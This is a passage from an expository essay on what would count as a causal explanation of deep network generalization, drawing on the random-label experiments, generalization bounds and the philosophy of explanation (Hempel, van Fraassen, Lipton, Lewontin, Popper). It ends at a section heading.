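# What Would Count as a Causal Explanation of Deep Network Generalization

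## The generalization puzzle and why a derivation is not yet an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, or parameters. In a deep network, these weights are arranged in many layers. A training program compares the network's answers with the right answers on a set of examples and gradually changes the weights to reduce the error. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes small random batches of examples and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error on the current batch. Deep networks are useful because they generalize, which means they also give good answers on inputs that were not in the training set.

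Why deep networks generalize is still an open question. Even *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which is optimistic about theory, describes them as generalizing better than the classical approaches "can guarantee or explain". Researchers have proposed several reasons, and they usually support each one with a theorem or a correlation across many trained networks. Judging whether either amounts to an explanation takes some philosophy of science, because one can derive or predict a fact without knowing what causes it.

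### Fitting and generalizing

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adapts a textbook example about mangoes. A shopper wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by color (from dark green to dark brown) and softness (from rock hard to mushy). Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier is any rule that marks off part of the square as "good". Say the shopper tastes 20 mangoes and draws a straight line that puts one of them on the wrong side, so the training error is 5%. The line gets 12 of the next 100 mangoes from the same stall wrong, so the test error is 12%. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error, which is 7 percentage points here. Both sets of mangoes come from the same stall because the standard theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one source.

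With a wigglier boundary, the shopper could reduce the training error to zero, which is called interpolation. How easily the shopper could do this depends on the capacity of the model class, meaning the flexibility of the whole family of classifiers. A straight line can separate the good mangoes from the bad among three mangoes, however they are labeled, provided the three points do not lie in a row. For any four mangoes, there is some labeling that a straight line cannot separate. Polynomial curves of unlimited degree can separate every labeling of any number of mangoes. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points, suitably placed, that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in the square and infinite for the polynomials.

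High capacity is worrying because if a class can fit any labels, including labels the shopper made up by tossing a coin, a perfect fit is no evidence of having learned anything about mangoes. Accordingly, theorems in classical learning theory bound the gap when capacity is small relative to the number of examples.

Those theorems give no reason to expect neural networks to generalize well. The networks can have hundreds of millions or even billions of parameters (*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, 2025), far more than they have training examples. They often interpolate their training data and still predict well. In some small experiments, test accuracy rises sharply long after training accuracy has become perfect, a phenomenon called grokking.

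### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) sharpened the puzzle with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in standard image datasets with a random one, then trained the same networks in the same way as before.

The two datasets were CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, whose layers scan the image for local patterns. They also used two multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. On ImageNet they used the larger Inception V3. They also trained the networks on the true labels with and without explicit regularizers,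 which are techniques for reducing overfitting. These were data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images), weight decay (steadily pulling all weights toward zero) and, on ImageNet only, dropout (randomly turning off units during training).

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularizers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularizers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
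|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 1,735,178 | 53.35% (weight decay only) | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 1,209,866 | 50.39% (weight decay only) | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | not given | 77.84% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

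Networks trained on random labels can do no better on test data than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Surprisingly, they still fitted the random labels in the training data. With regularizers off, the small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 points on the true labels and about 90 on the random ones, though only the labels had changed. Fitting the random labels required no change to the learning rate and lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the training error stayed at zero while the test error climbed steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks were using whatever signal remained and fitting the noise as well.

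A short theorem in the same paper makes this less mysterious. A two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any outputs on *n* examples of *d* input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

The phrase "generalizes well" is imprecise here. With regularizers off, all four CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy ranged from about 50% to about 86%. They were trained on the same data and had weight counts of the same order of magnitude. An explanation of why networks do better than guessing would not necessarily explain these differences in test accuracy.

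A quantity that has the same value in both runs of the experiment cannot, on its own, account for the difference between them. This rules out the number of weights and VC dimension. Rademacher complexity, which is related to VC dimension, measures how well the best classifier in a class matches coin-flip labels on average. For networks that fit random labels, it should be close to its maximum of 1, which makes the bound based on it trivial. Uniform stability is the most that a training algorithm's result can change when a single example is swapped. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot account for the difference between the runs either.

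Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why a network's capacity is still too high to account for generalization, even if we count only the functions that training can reach. If this *effective* capacity were low, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too. Test error on random labels is stuck at 90%, so training error would have to be nearly as high, but it was zero.

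Explicit regularizers do help, especially on ImageNet, where turning them all off cost 18 points. But the networks still did far better than guessing without them, and most could still fit random labels with them on. (AlexNet with weight decay was an exception and failed to converge.)

The experiment does not rule out factors that act together with the data. An optimizer that is identical in both runs may still be needed for the good result on true labels; the experiment shows only that it is not enough. Zhang and colleagues observe that training was easy in both runs and conclude that whatever makes it easy must differ from "the true cause of generalization". They conclude this a little too quickly, because whatever makes training easy could still be part of the cause, though not the whole of it.

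Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, split what remains into two questions. With the network and training procedure fixed, what property of a dataset controls the generalization gap? And why doesn't gradient descent simply memorize real data the way it memorizes random data? They illustrate both with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples, small enough to work out by hand. In their "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own, plus a sixth feature that always agrees with the label, while in their "random" dataset the sixth feature is blank.

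Setting the first four weights to 1 and the other two to 0 fits both datasets perfectly, but it predicts 0 on a fifth, held-out example whose correct answer is −1. On the random dataset, gradient descent from zero reaches this solution. On the real dataset, all four examples push the sixth weight in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as each of the first four. Training ends with a weight of 0.2 on each of the four private features and 0.8 on the shared one, which gives a prediction of −0.8 for the fifth example. This toy model doesn't establish whether large networks work the same way, but it has the structure of the puzzle, because the model could memorize either dataset and training leads it to memorize only the random one.

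Networks trained on random labels may not simply memorize them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments on networks trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, so the networks had learned something about the images even though the labels carried no information.

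### Four rival claims

Most of the answers that researchers have offered fall under four claims.

The first attributes generalization to the optimizer's implicit bias, its tendency to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others without being designed to. In the clearest example, from Zhang and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent on a linear model whose weights start at zero ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

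According to the flatness claim, a network should do well on new data if training ends at a point where small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss. A sharp minimum, where such changes raise the loss a lot, should go with overfitting.

On the simplicity-prior account, the optimizer matters much less, because random weights already compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. Most weight settings that fit the data would then compute a simple function, and almost any search would find one of them.

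In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that networks succeed by exploiting regularities in the data like those in photographs, and may fail on data without them. In photographs, brightness changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, with the same statistics at every scale.

Some of these claims conflict more than others. Batterman and Woodward find it plausible that stochastic gradient descent favors functions with small norm, but they object that this does not explain why such a preference *works*, and for that they appeal to the smoothness of images. Implicit bias and the simplicity prior are more direct rivals, because if random search generalizes as well as gradient descent does, the optimizer contributes little to generalization. The evidence on this is mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*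 (2025) recounts two experiments that compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some of them fit the training data. One found that guess and check generalized about as well as gradient descent, and the other found that it generalized worse. The dispute is still unresolved, judging by the subtitle of *Deep lifts* (2026), which is about networks generalizing "even with the dumbest optimizer".

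### Deriving and explaining

A good enough theorem would be sufficient to explain generalization under the account of explanation that dominated the mid-twentieth century. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. One of their examples is the mercury column in a thermometer, which first drops and then rises when the thermometer is put in hot water. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer.

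Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The fact being explained must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable by observation, and they must be true. On this account, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether someone gives the argument after the event or before it.

Generalization bounds fit this mold fairly well. The conditions are that the examples are drawn independently from one source, that there are a certain number of them, and that the model class has a certain capacity. The theorem takes the place of the law. The conclusion is that the gap is below some number with a probability of, say, 95%. Hempel's account can cover this because he later extended it to premises that make a fact highly probable instead of certain. The fit is imperfect because a theorem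 is mathematics, so all the empirical content has to come from the conditions. A bound of "at most 100%" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't imply that the gap is small. But a tight bound whose conditions hold for the networks people actually use would solve the puzzle by Hempel's standard.

But a deduction can meet this standard without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the best-known example. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-meter flagpole casts a ten-meter shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same law, but this deduction doesn't explain the height, because the shadow doesn't cause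 it.

Theorems about learning can also support deductions in both directions. Chatterjee and Zielinski rely on a result that generalization is equivalent to a suitably defined form of stability, weaker than uniform stability. Stability here means that the trained model does not depend much on any single example. From the equivalence one can deduce a small generalization gap from stability, or stability from a small gap, but the proof does not show which, if either, causes the other. They might even be the same fact described in two ways. Chatterjee and Zielinski also give an account of how the gradients from different examples add up during training. If their theory is a causal explanation, as they take it to be, it is because of that account.

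Correlations have a different problem, which is that two things can be correlated without either causing the other. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because low air pressure causes both. Suppose that across thousands of trained networks, flatter minima go with smaller generalization gaps. Flatness may lead a network to compute a simpler function, which then generalizes better. In that case flatness is a cause, and simplicity is the mediator through which it works. But simple functions may instead tend both to sit in flat regions and to generalize, which would make simplicity a confounder and flatness only a predictor, like the barometer reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that chains and common causes can produce the same pattern of statistical dependence, so measuring the same three quantities in more networks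 would not settle the question. Settling it requires an experiment that changes flatness directly and checks whether the gap changes.

A deduction can also include a premise that is irrelevant to why its conclusion is true. No man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so John Jones will not become pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills have nothing to do with why he won't become pregnant. Similarly, one could deduce that the small Inception network generalizes on CIFAR-10 from the premise that such networks do so when they train with weight decay. But when Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay in the runs without cropping, test accuracy fell only from 86.03% to 85.75%.

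Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, raises the further difficulty that many deep learning theorems hold only for simplified networks, such as linear networks with a single hidden layer. Räz suggests reading these theorems as how-possibly explanations, which show one way a behavior could come about but leave open whether it comes about that way in networks without the simplification. His examples are theorems about training and about what networks can represent, but a proof about generalization in linear models can be read the same way.

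Philosophers responded to the counterexamples with several new accounts of explanation, three of which bear on networks. On the interventionist account, X explains Y if Y would change under an intervention on X, meaning a change to X that can affect Y only through X. On the mechanistic account, an explanation describes the parts of a system and how their organized activity produces its behavior. On the unificationist account of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, to explain is to derive many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) surveys the causal accounts that philosophers have developed since about 1990.

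Philosophers have only recently turned to the generalization of neural networks. Batterman and Woodward wrote in 2025 that it had received "virtually no philosophical attention", a slight exaggeration, since Sterkenburg and colleagues list a handful of papers going back to 2018. Woodward is the leading proponent of the interventionist account. Sterkenburg and colleagues criticize appeals to simplicity. The classical theorems connect the low capacity of a *class* of models to a small generalization gap. Newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the one function that training finds, such as its small norm or short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this to generalization in a comparable way. If they are right, anyone who attributes generalization to simple solutions also needs evidence that simple functions suit the data.

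## Which contrast the why-question asks about

The question "why do deep networks generalize?" does not specify a point of comparison. It could mean why they do better than guessing or why they do better than older methods, and the same fact rarely answers both. Supporters of the four claims disagree partly because they have different comparisons in mind.

### Rather than what?

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) asks why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative is that he gave it back to Eve untouched, but not if the alternative is that he ate some other fruit from the garden, which would have fed him just as well. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. People seldom state it, because the context usually makes it clear.

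A why-question can have an answer for one contrast class and none for another. Paresis is a brain disease that develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose everyone in the son's country club has had untreated syphilis too. Then his syphilis doesn't explain why he has paresis and the other members don't, and van Fraassen holds that this question has no answer.

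In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposes that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, when there was no drought. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when an equally dry country didn't. The Indian government's failure to store enough food might explain that. Lipton bases this rule on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for the one possible cause that two otherwise similar cases don't share.

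The philosopher David Lewis proposed a weaker rule, under which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q need only cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. His example was that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that the rule would accept this explanation even if Oxford had invited him too, since an invitation from Monash would not have caused him to go to Oxford. The explanation therefore also has to show that Q lacked a corresponding cause.

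A deduction from laws can fail to explain the contrast in question. In the thermometer example, the laws of thermal expansion explain why the mercury rose rather than fell. Lipton points out that a deduction from these laws would probably not explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass, because one of its premises is that the glass held.

### Five questions about networks

At least five different questions go under the name of the generalization puzzle.

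| Question | What stays the same | What differs | Claims that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this network generalize on true labels rather than random ones? | Architecture, optimizer, images | Labels, and therefore the trained weights | Data structure, with flatness or simplicity at most as mediators |
| Why does training find this interpolating solution rather than a bad one? | Architecture, training data, perfect fit | Weights | Implicit bias, simplicity prior, flatness |
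| Why does a network beat another method on this data? | Data | Model class, and often the way of searching it | Simplicity prior or implicit bias, if the other method lacks the same preference |
| Why does one training setting beat another? | Data and all other settings | One setting, such as the learning rate | Implicit bias, flatness |
| Why do networks generalize when classical theory gave no reason to expect it? | The networks and the data | What happened and what people expected | Any of the four |

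**True or random labels.** The random-label experiment changed only the labels, so Lipton's rule excludes the architecture and the optimizer. The explanation has to start from the part of the data that differed, which is the connection between image and label. The images, with their smooth surfaces and sharp edges, were the same in both runs. The trained weights also differed, perhaps in flatness or simplicity, but those differences came from the labels.

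The good result may still depend on the optimizer. Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke is similar. Many causes of the smoke also cause the car to run normally, so they don't explain why it is smoking rather than running normally. But removing one of them might stop the engine.

The experiment also could not have shown what the optimizer contributes. The network failed on random labels because there was nothing to learn, and any other classifier would have failed for the same reason. That reason does little to explain what networks do right when there is something to learn.

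We can ask why training ends at a good interpolating solution rather than a bad one. The data alone can't explain this, because both solutions fit the same data. A learning method needs a class of candidate functions and a way to choose among those that fit equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the instruction to minimize training error leaves such ties open, and that the optimizer breaks them.

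The bad solution is usually one that training never reached, which makes the question harder to test. Lipton admits that his rule is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare. "Guess and check" helps because it provides a second actual case with the same architecture and data but a different search method.

A full answer has to explain two separate things: why training arrives at this solution, and why this solution predicts better than the others. Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) similarly separates explaining why someone has cancer, for which we may cite smoking, from explaining why smoking causes cancer, which requires the mechanism that links the two. Batterman and Woodward's objection about small norm concerns the second question, the link between the optimizer's preference and good predictions.

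The philosopher Kareem Khalifa notes that explaining why Jane, rather than John, did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. "Why do networks do well on photographs?" is ambiguous in the same way. The contrast may be with another method on the same photographs or with the same network on other data.

The small Inception network, for example, did far better on CIFAR-10 than the perceptrons. They all learned from the same photographs, so the structure of photographs can't by itself explain the gap, just as the shared optimizer couldn't explain the difference in the random-label experiment. The convolutional layers are a more likely explanation, though they may help only because nearby pixels in photographs are related.

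Checking whether the worse method lacks the proposed cause matters most when the question is why a network generalizes better than a support vector machine. A support vector machine is an older method that draws a flat boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest examples. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes it as choosing the weights with the smallest norm that keep every example outside a set margin. A preference for small norm therefore cannot be the whole explanation of the network's advantage, because both methods may have one. The explanation would also have to include how the two preferences differ, for instance that the same norm favors different functions in the two models.

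Researchers often compare networks that differ in a single setting, such as learning rate, width or depth, and ask why one generalizes better. Dziugaite and colleagues made such comparisons across thousands of training runs and found that a generalization measure can predict the effect of changing one setting but fail for another. The explanation may therefore depend on which setting was changed.

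The effects are also often small compared with the overall generalization to be explained. Regularizers added only 3.3 points to the small Inception network's accuracy, and a theory that fully explained that gain might explain nothing about why the network did so much better than guessing without regularizers.

**What happened or what people expected.** The last question in the table is unusual because it contrasts the result with an expectation. The classical theorems don't guarantee that networks with such high capacity will generalize, but they don't predict failure either. A guarantee would have to hold for every source of data, so networks could fail on some sources and still do well on photographs. The stronger belief that a perfect fit is a sign of overfitting was a statistical intuition that went beyond the theorems.

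Van Fraassen observes that an explanation sometimes only removes puzzlement about how something *could* have happened. Any of the four claims could meet this fairly low standard if it were true of some networks, because each concerns something the classical theorems leave out. But that would not explain why the networks people actually use do well.

There are other questions besides these five. Batterman and Woodward distinguish the question of why networks work in general from the question of why a particular network makes certain classifications rather than others. A researcher could work out which features of a photograph led a network to label it "cat" instead of "dog" and still not know why networks generalize.

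### How much is due to the data?

When two factors both matter, it is natural to ask how much each contributes. Suppose one learner is biased toward smooth functions, whose output changes gradually with the input, and another toward rough functions, whose output changes abruptly. Suppose also that the right answers vary smoothly in one dataset and roughly in the other, and that each learner reaches 95% accuracy when its bias matches the data and 60% when it doesn't.

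| | Smooth data | Rough data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that prefers smooth functions | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Learner that prefers rough functions | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Average | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Changing the learner or the data alone always changes accuracy by 35 points, but the average effect of each is zero because the direction of the change depends on the other factor. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. For example, preferring smooth functions raises accuracy by 35 points on smooth data and lowers it by 35 points on rough data.

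The success of the smooth learner on smooth data can't be split into a share due to the data and a share due to the learner, because there is no fixed total to divide. Changing the data alone would lower performance by 35 points, and so would changing the learner alone. These losses add up to 70 points, but changing both at once would not lower performance at all.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin makes this argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 article). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing about who contributed more. One of Lewontin's hypothetical cases has the same pattern as the table. Neither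 genes nor environment has an overall effect, though the trait responds to both.

Scientists often try to get around this by apportioning the *variation* in an outcome. The standard technique, analysis of variance, divides the variation across a sample into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction. If all four combinations in the table are equally common, it assigns 0% of the variation to the learner, 0% to the data and 100% to the interaction.

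Lewontin's objection is that these shares depend on which cases are in the sample. Suppose a researcher tests both learners equally often, but 90% of the datasets are smooth. The smooth learner now averages 91.5% and the rough one 63.5%, and the learner's share of the variation rises from 0% to 64%. Suppose another researcher uses both kinds of data equally often, but 90% of the learners prefer smooth functions. Then the data's share is 64%. The two researchers would disagree about what matters most, even though the accuracies in the table are the same for both. Something similar could easily happen in deep learning, where one group may compare many training methods on a few photograph datasets, while another runs one standard network on many kinds of data.

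Apportioning works for some causes. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add up. Accuracy can't be divided this way between a learner and a dataset, because there is no accuracy that the data would produce without a learner.

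*Differences* in accuracy could still add up. If a better learner added 10 points on either dataset, and better data added 20 points with either learner, we could attribute 10 of the 30 points of improvement to the learner. Lewontin accepts that analysis of variance can recover causal relationships when effects add up like this, but he warns against assuming that they do just because that is the simplest hypothesis. The table shows how badly that assumption can go wrong.

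Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that apportioning makes no sense for a single organism, but allows that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population, and argues that analysis of variance measures this badly. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, propose a way to divide responsibility between two yes-or-no risk factors after a bad outcome has occurred. So it is possible to define shares. But the table looks the same if learner and data trade places, so any rule that treats the two factors alike must give them equal shares, which would add nothing to what the table already shows.

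Batterman and Woodward report a dispute of this kind about networks. A referee suggested that if a network prefers low-norm functions and these suit images, this preference restricts the network's effective class of functions and doesn't show that the data matter. That attributes the result in the table's top-left cell to the learner, but one could equally attribute it to the data.

A better question is what would change if either the data or the learner changed while the other stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a view, defended by Jonathan Schaffer, that causal claims have a contrast on both sides: *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**. For example, given a learner that prefers smooth functions, smooth rather than rough data cause an accuracy of 95% rather than 60%. This claim is definite and testable, and it is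 compatible with the matching claim that holds the data fixed and varies the learner.

### Whether this makes every claim right

If we can choose a different question for each claim, perhaps all four are trivially right. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a similar objection to van Fraassen's theory, in which context determines which factors are relevant. They argued that without further constraints, anything could explain anything. If van Fraassen added constraints strong enough to prevent this, they said, he would have to accept that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he denies.

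That last point is a problem for van Fraassen's philosophy of science more than for the study of networks, since anyone looking for a causal explanation already assumes that some factors are causes and others aren't. Van Fraassen also lets context select only among factors that science already counts as relevant. He discusses a fatal car accident that a town planner blames on tall shrubbery at the turn and a mechanic blames on faulty brakes. The planner takes the brakes as given and says that the driver would have survived with a clear view. The mechanic does the reverse, and both can be right. But the mechanic is wrong if the brakes were in perfect order, whatever question anyone was asking.

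Choosing a contrast doesn't identify a cause, either. Van Fraassen considers Bengt Hansson's proposal that a good answer only has to make P more probable than its alternatives are on average. By that standard, a falling barometer would explain a storm, even though it doesn't cause the storm.

An answer can also be right over one range of cases and wrong over another. Dziugaite and colleagues ask why a support vector machine generalizes. If there are far more examples than input dimensions, the low capacity of flat boundaries is enough to explain it, and any flat boundary that separated the training examples would also have generalized. If the number of dimensions keeps growing and the machine generalizes just as well, capacity can't explain the steady performance, because capacity grows with the dimensions. The margin might explain it, provided the data leave a wide enough space between the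 classes.

Stating the contrast also clarifies where the four claims conflict. Implicit bias and data structure can both be part of the truth, like the learner and the data in the table. But implicit bias and the simplicity prior give different answers to why training finds a good interpolating solution rather than a bad one. The comparison with guess and check therefore matters to both. If this random search does much worse than gradient descent on the same network and data, the simplicity prior can be at most part of the answer.

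## Why a valid but vacuous bound cannot be refuted by experiment

To test a generalization bound, one can train a network, measure its test error and check whether the error exceeds the bound. A vacuous bound is consistent with every possible test error, so no experiment can refute it, however badly the network predicts.

### A bound that forbids nothing

The classical bound rests on uniform convergence, which means that training error comes close to true error for every classifier in a class at once. True error is the error over the whole source of data, which test error estimates. Suppose there are two possible labels and *n* training examples drawn independently from the source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

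true error ≤ training error + √[(8/*n*) · ln(4Π(2*n*)/δ)]

Here Π(2*n*) is the largest number of different ways the class can label 2*n* points. For straight lines in the mango square, this number grows no faster than the cube of *n*. With 50,000 mangoes and δ = 5%, the margin (the square root) is 0.079. If a line makes no mistakes on those mangoes, with 95% probability it will get fewer than 8% of new ones wrong.

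If a network can label 2*n* points in every possible way, then Π(2*n*) = 2²ⁿ. The logarithm then contains the term 2*n* ln 2, the *n* cancels, and the margin becomes √[16 ln 2 + (8/*n*) ln(4/δ)], which is always above 3.33, or 333%. More examples can't bring it below that as long as the network can still label twice that many points in every possible way, and this takes surprisingly few weights. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a two-layer network with about 203,000 weights can do this for 100,000 uncropped images of CIFAR-10 size, twice the number in the training set.

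*Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) gives a version with smaller constants. For such a network, it bounds the Rademacher complexity by about 1.18, which is vacuous because the complexity cannot exceed 1.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation and identified a claim's empirical content with the outcomes it forbids. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) retells his example of two hypotheses about a law of nature. The hypothesis that the law is a straight line forbids more outcomes than the hypothesis that it is a parabola, because a straight line is mathematically a special case of a parabola.

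After a perfect fit to 50,000 mangoes, the bound for straight lines rules out any error above 7.9%. The bound for the network rules out only errors above 333%. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, this bound has no empirical content. The small Inception network had a test error of about 14% after training on true labels and about 90% after training on random ones, and both are consistent with the bound.

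Strictly speaking, even the bound for straight lines rules out no result, because it allows violations with a probability of up to 5%. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's idea does not extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses. This matters little in practice, because researchers can repeat the test. If the bound holds, the probability of three violations in three independent trials is at most 1 in 8,000.

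### What an experiment can test

People use the same formula to make three different claims, and experiments bear on them differently.

The bound is a mathematical theorem, so no data can refute it. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this is why the success of interpolating networks doesn't contradict the classical theory. If researchers kept finding errors above a correctly proved bound, they would have to conclude that the examples were not independent draws from one source, perhaps because the test data came from somewhere else. Buchholz and Raidl describe a similar problem that the philosopher Imre Lakatos raised about science in general, which is that scientists can often save a theory from contrary evidence by changing an auxiliary assumption. With a theorem, they have to reject an assumption, because only the assumptions can be false.

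A tracking claim is the stronger claim that the bound's value rises and falls with the real error. An explanatory claim is that the complexity term in the bound is why the error is low. Both are about actual networks, and either can be false even though the theorem is true.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether generalization bounds track test error as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks, five layers deep and 1,024 units wide, on different numbers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once the network classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a set margin. Test error fell roughly as *m*^−0.43, where *m* is the number of training examples, but two published bounds grew at least as fast as *m*^0.68. At these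 rates, 16 times as much data would cut the error to less than a third and multiply the bounds by more than six.

The bounds grew because of the norms in their formulas. They divide by the square root of *m*, but they also multiply by quantities such as the distance the weights have moved from their starting values, and these quantities grew faster than the square root of *m*. The bounds behaved better when Nagarajan and Kolter used larger batches, so the result doesn't show that such bounds always move the wrong way. But a tracking claim that holds only for some batch sizes is much weaker than the one people usually want.

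Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a bound for support vector machines that is proportional to the norm of the learned weights. Dividing all the weights by 100 after training leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged, so the machine makes the same predictions and the same errors, but the formula now gives a value 100 times lower. This refutes the idea that a small norm by itself causes low error, but not the theorem, which applies only when the weights are large enough to keep every training example outside a set margin. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the norm as an effect of the data and the training rule interacting, so it can still be a good predictor of error as long as nobody changes it directly.

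### A good classifier with no good bound

Applying the uniform convergence bound to a smaller class does not always repair it. Most of the functions that a network could compute are never reached by training, which is a reason to exclude them. But Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which the bound remains vacuous even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with very low test error.

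Each input in the example has two parts, signal and noise. The signal is a short list of numbers that points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1. The noise is a list of random numbers unrelated to the label, with far more entries than there are training examples. The classifier is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example.

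Training adds each example to the weights, with its sign flipped if the label is −1. The signal parts all line up and reinforce each other, while the noise parts pile up as a record of the particular examples. Take an input whose label is +1:

- If the input is new, its signal contributes +4 to the total. Its noise is almost unrelated to the stored noise and contributes close to 0, so the prediction is correct.
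- If the input is a training example, its signal again contributes +4. Its noise matches its own stored copy and contributes about +32. The total is about +36, which is also correct.
- If the input is a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the signal contributes +4 and the noise about −32. The total is about −28, so the prediction is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example therefore produces a "bad" dataset in which the classifier gets every example wrong. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the source is exactly as likely to produce this dataset as the original.

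Uniform convergence lets us set aside a small fraction δ of unlucky datasets, but we must set aside the same datasets for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, and together these make up far more than δ of all datasets. So for some training set, both it and its reversed twin remain. The classifier trained on that set has a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on the twin. The bound has to cover this difference, so it must be close to 100%.

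This classifier generalizes because the signal outweighs the noise on new inputs. A vacuous bound therefore doesn't imply that we lack an explanation, only that this kind of bound doesn't capture it.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They built the bad dataset by moving every training point to the other sphere and switching its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even though its error on fresh points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training examples.

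The result covers only two-sided bounds on the difference between training and true error, which are the kind existing techniques give, and it leaves open whether explicit regularization would help. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, notes a 2020 reply that rescues uniform convergence by applying it to a surrogate instead of the trained classifier. In the linear example, a natural surrogate would be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. But then a separate argument has to show that the original classifier predicts about as well as the surrogate.

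### Noisy labels and the limits of tight bounds

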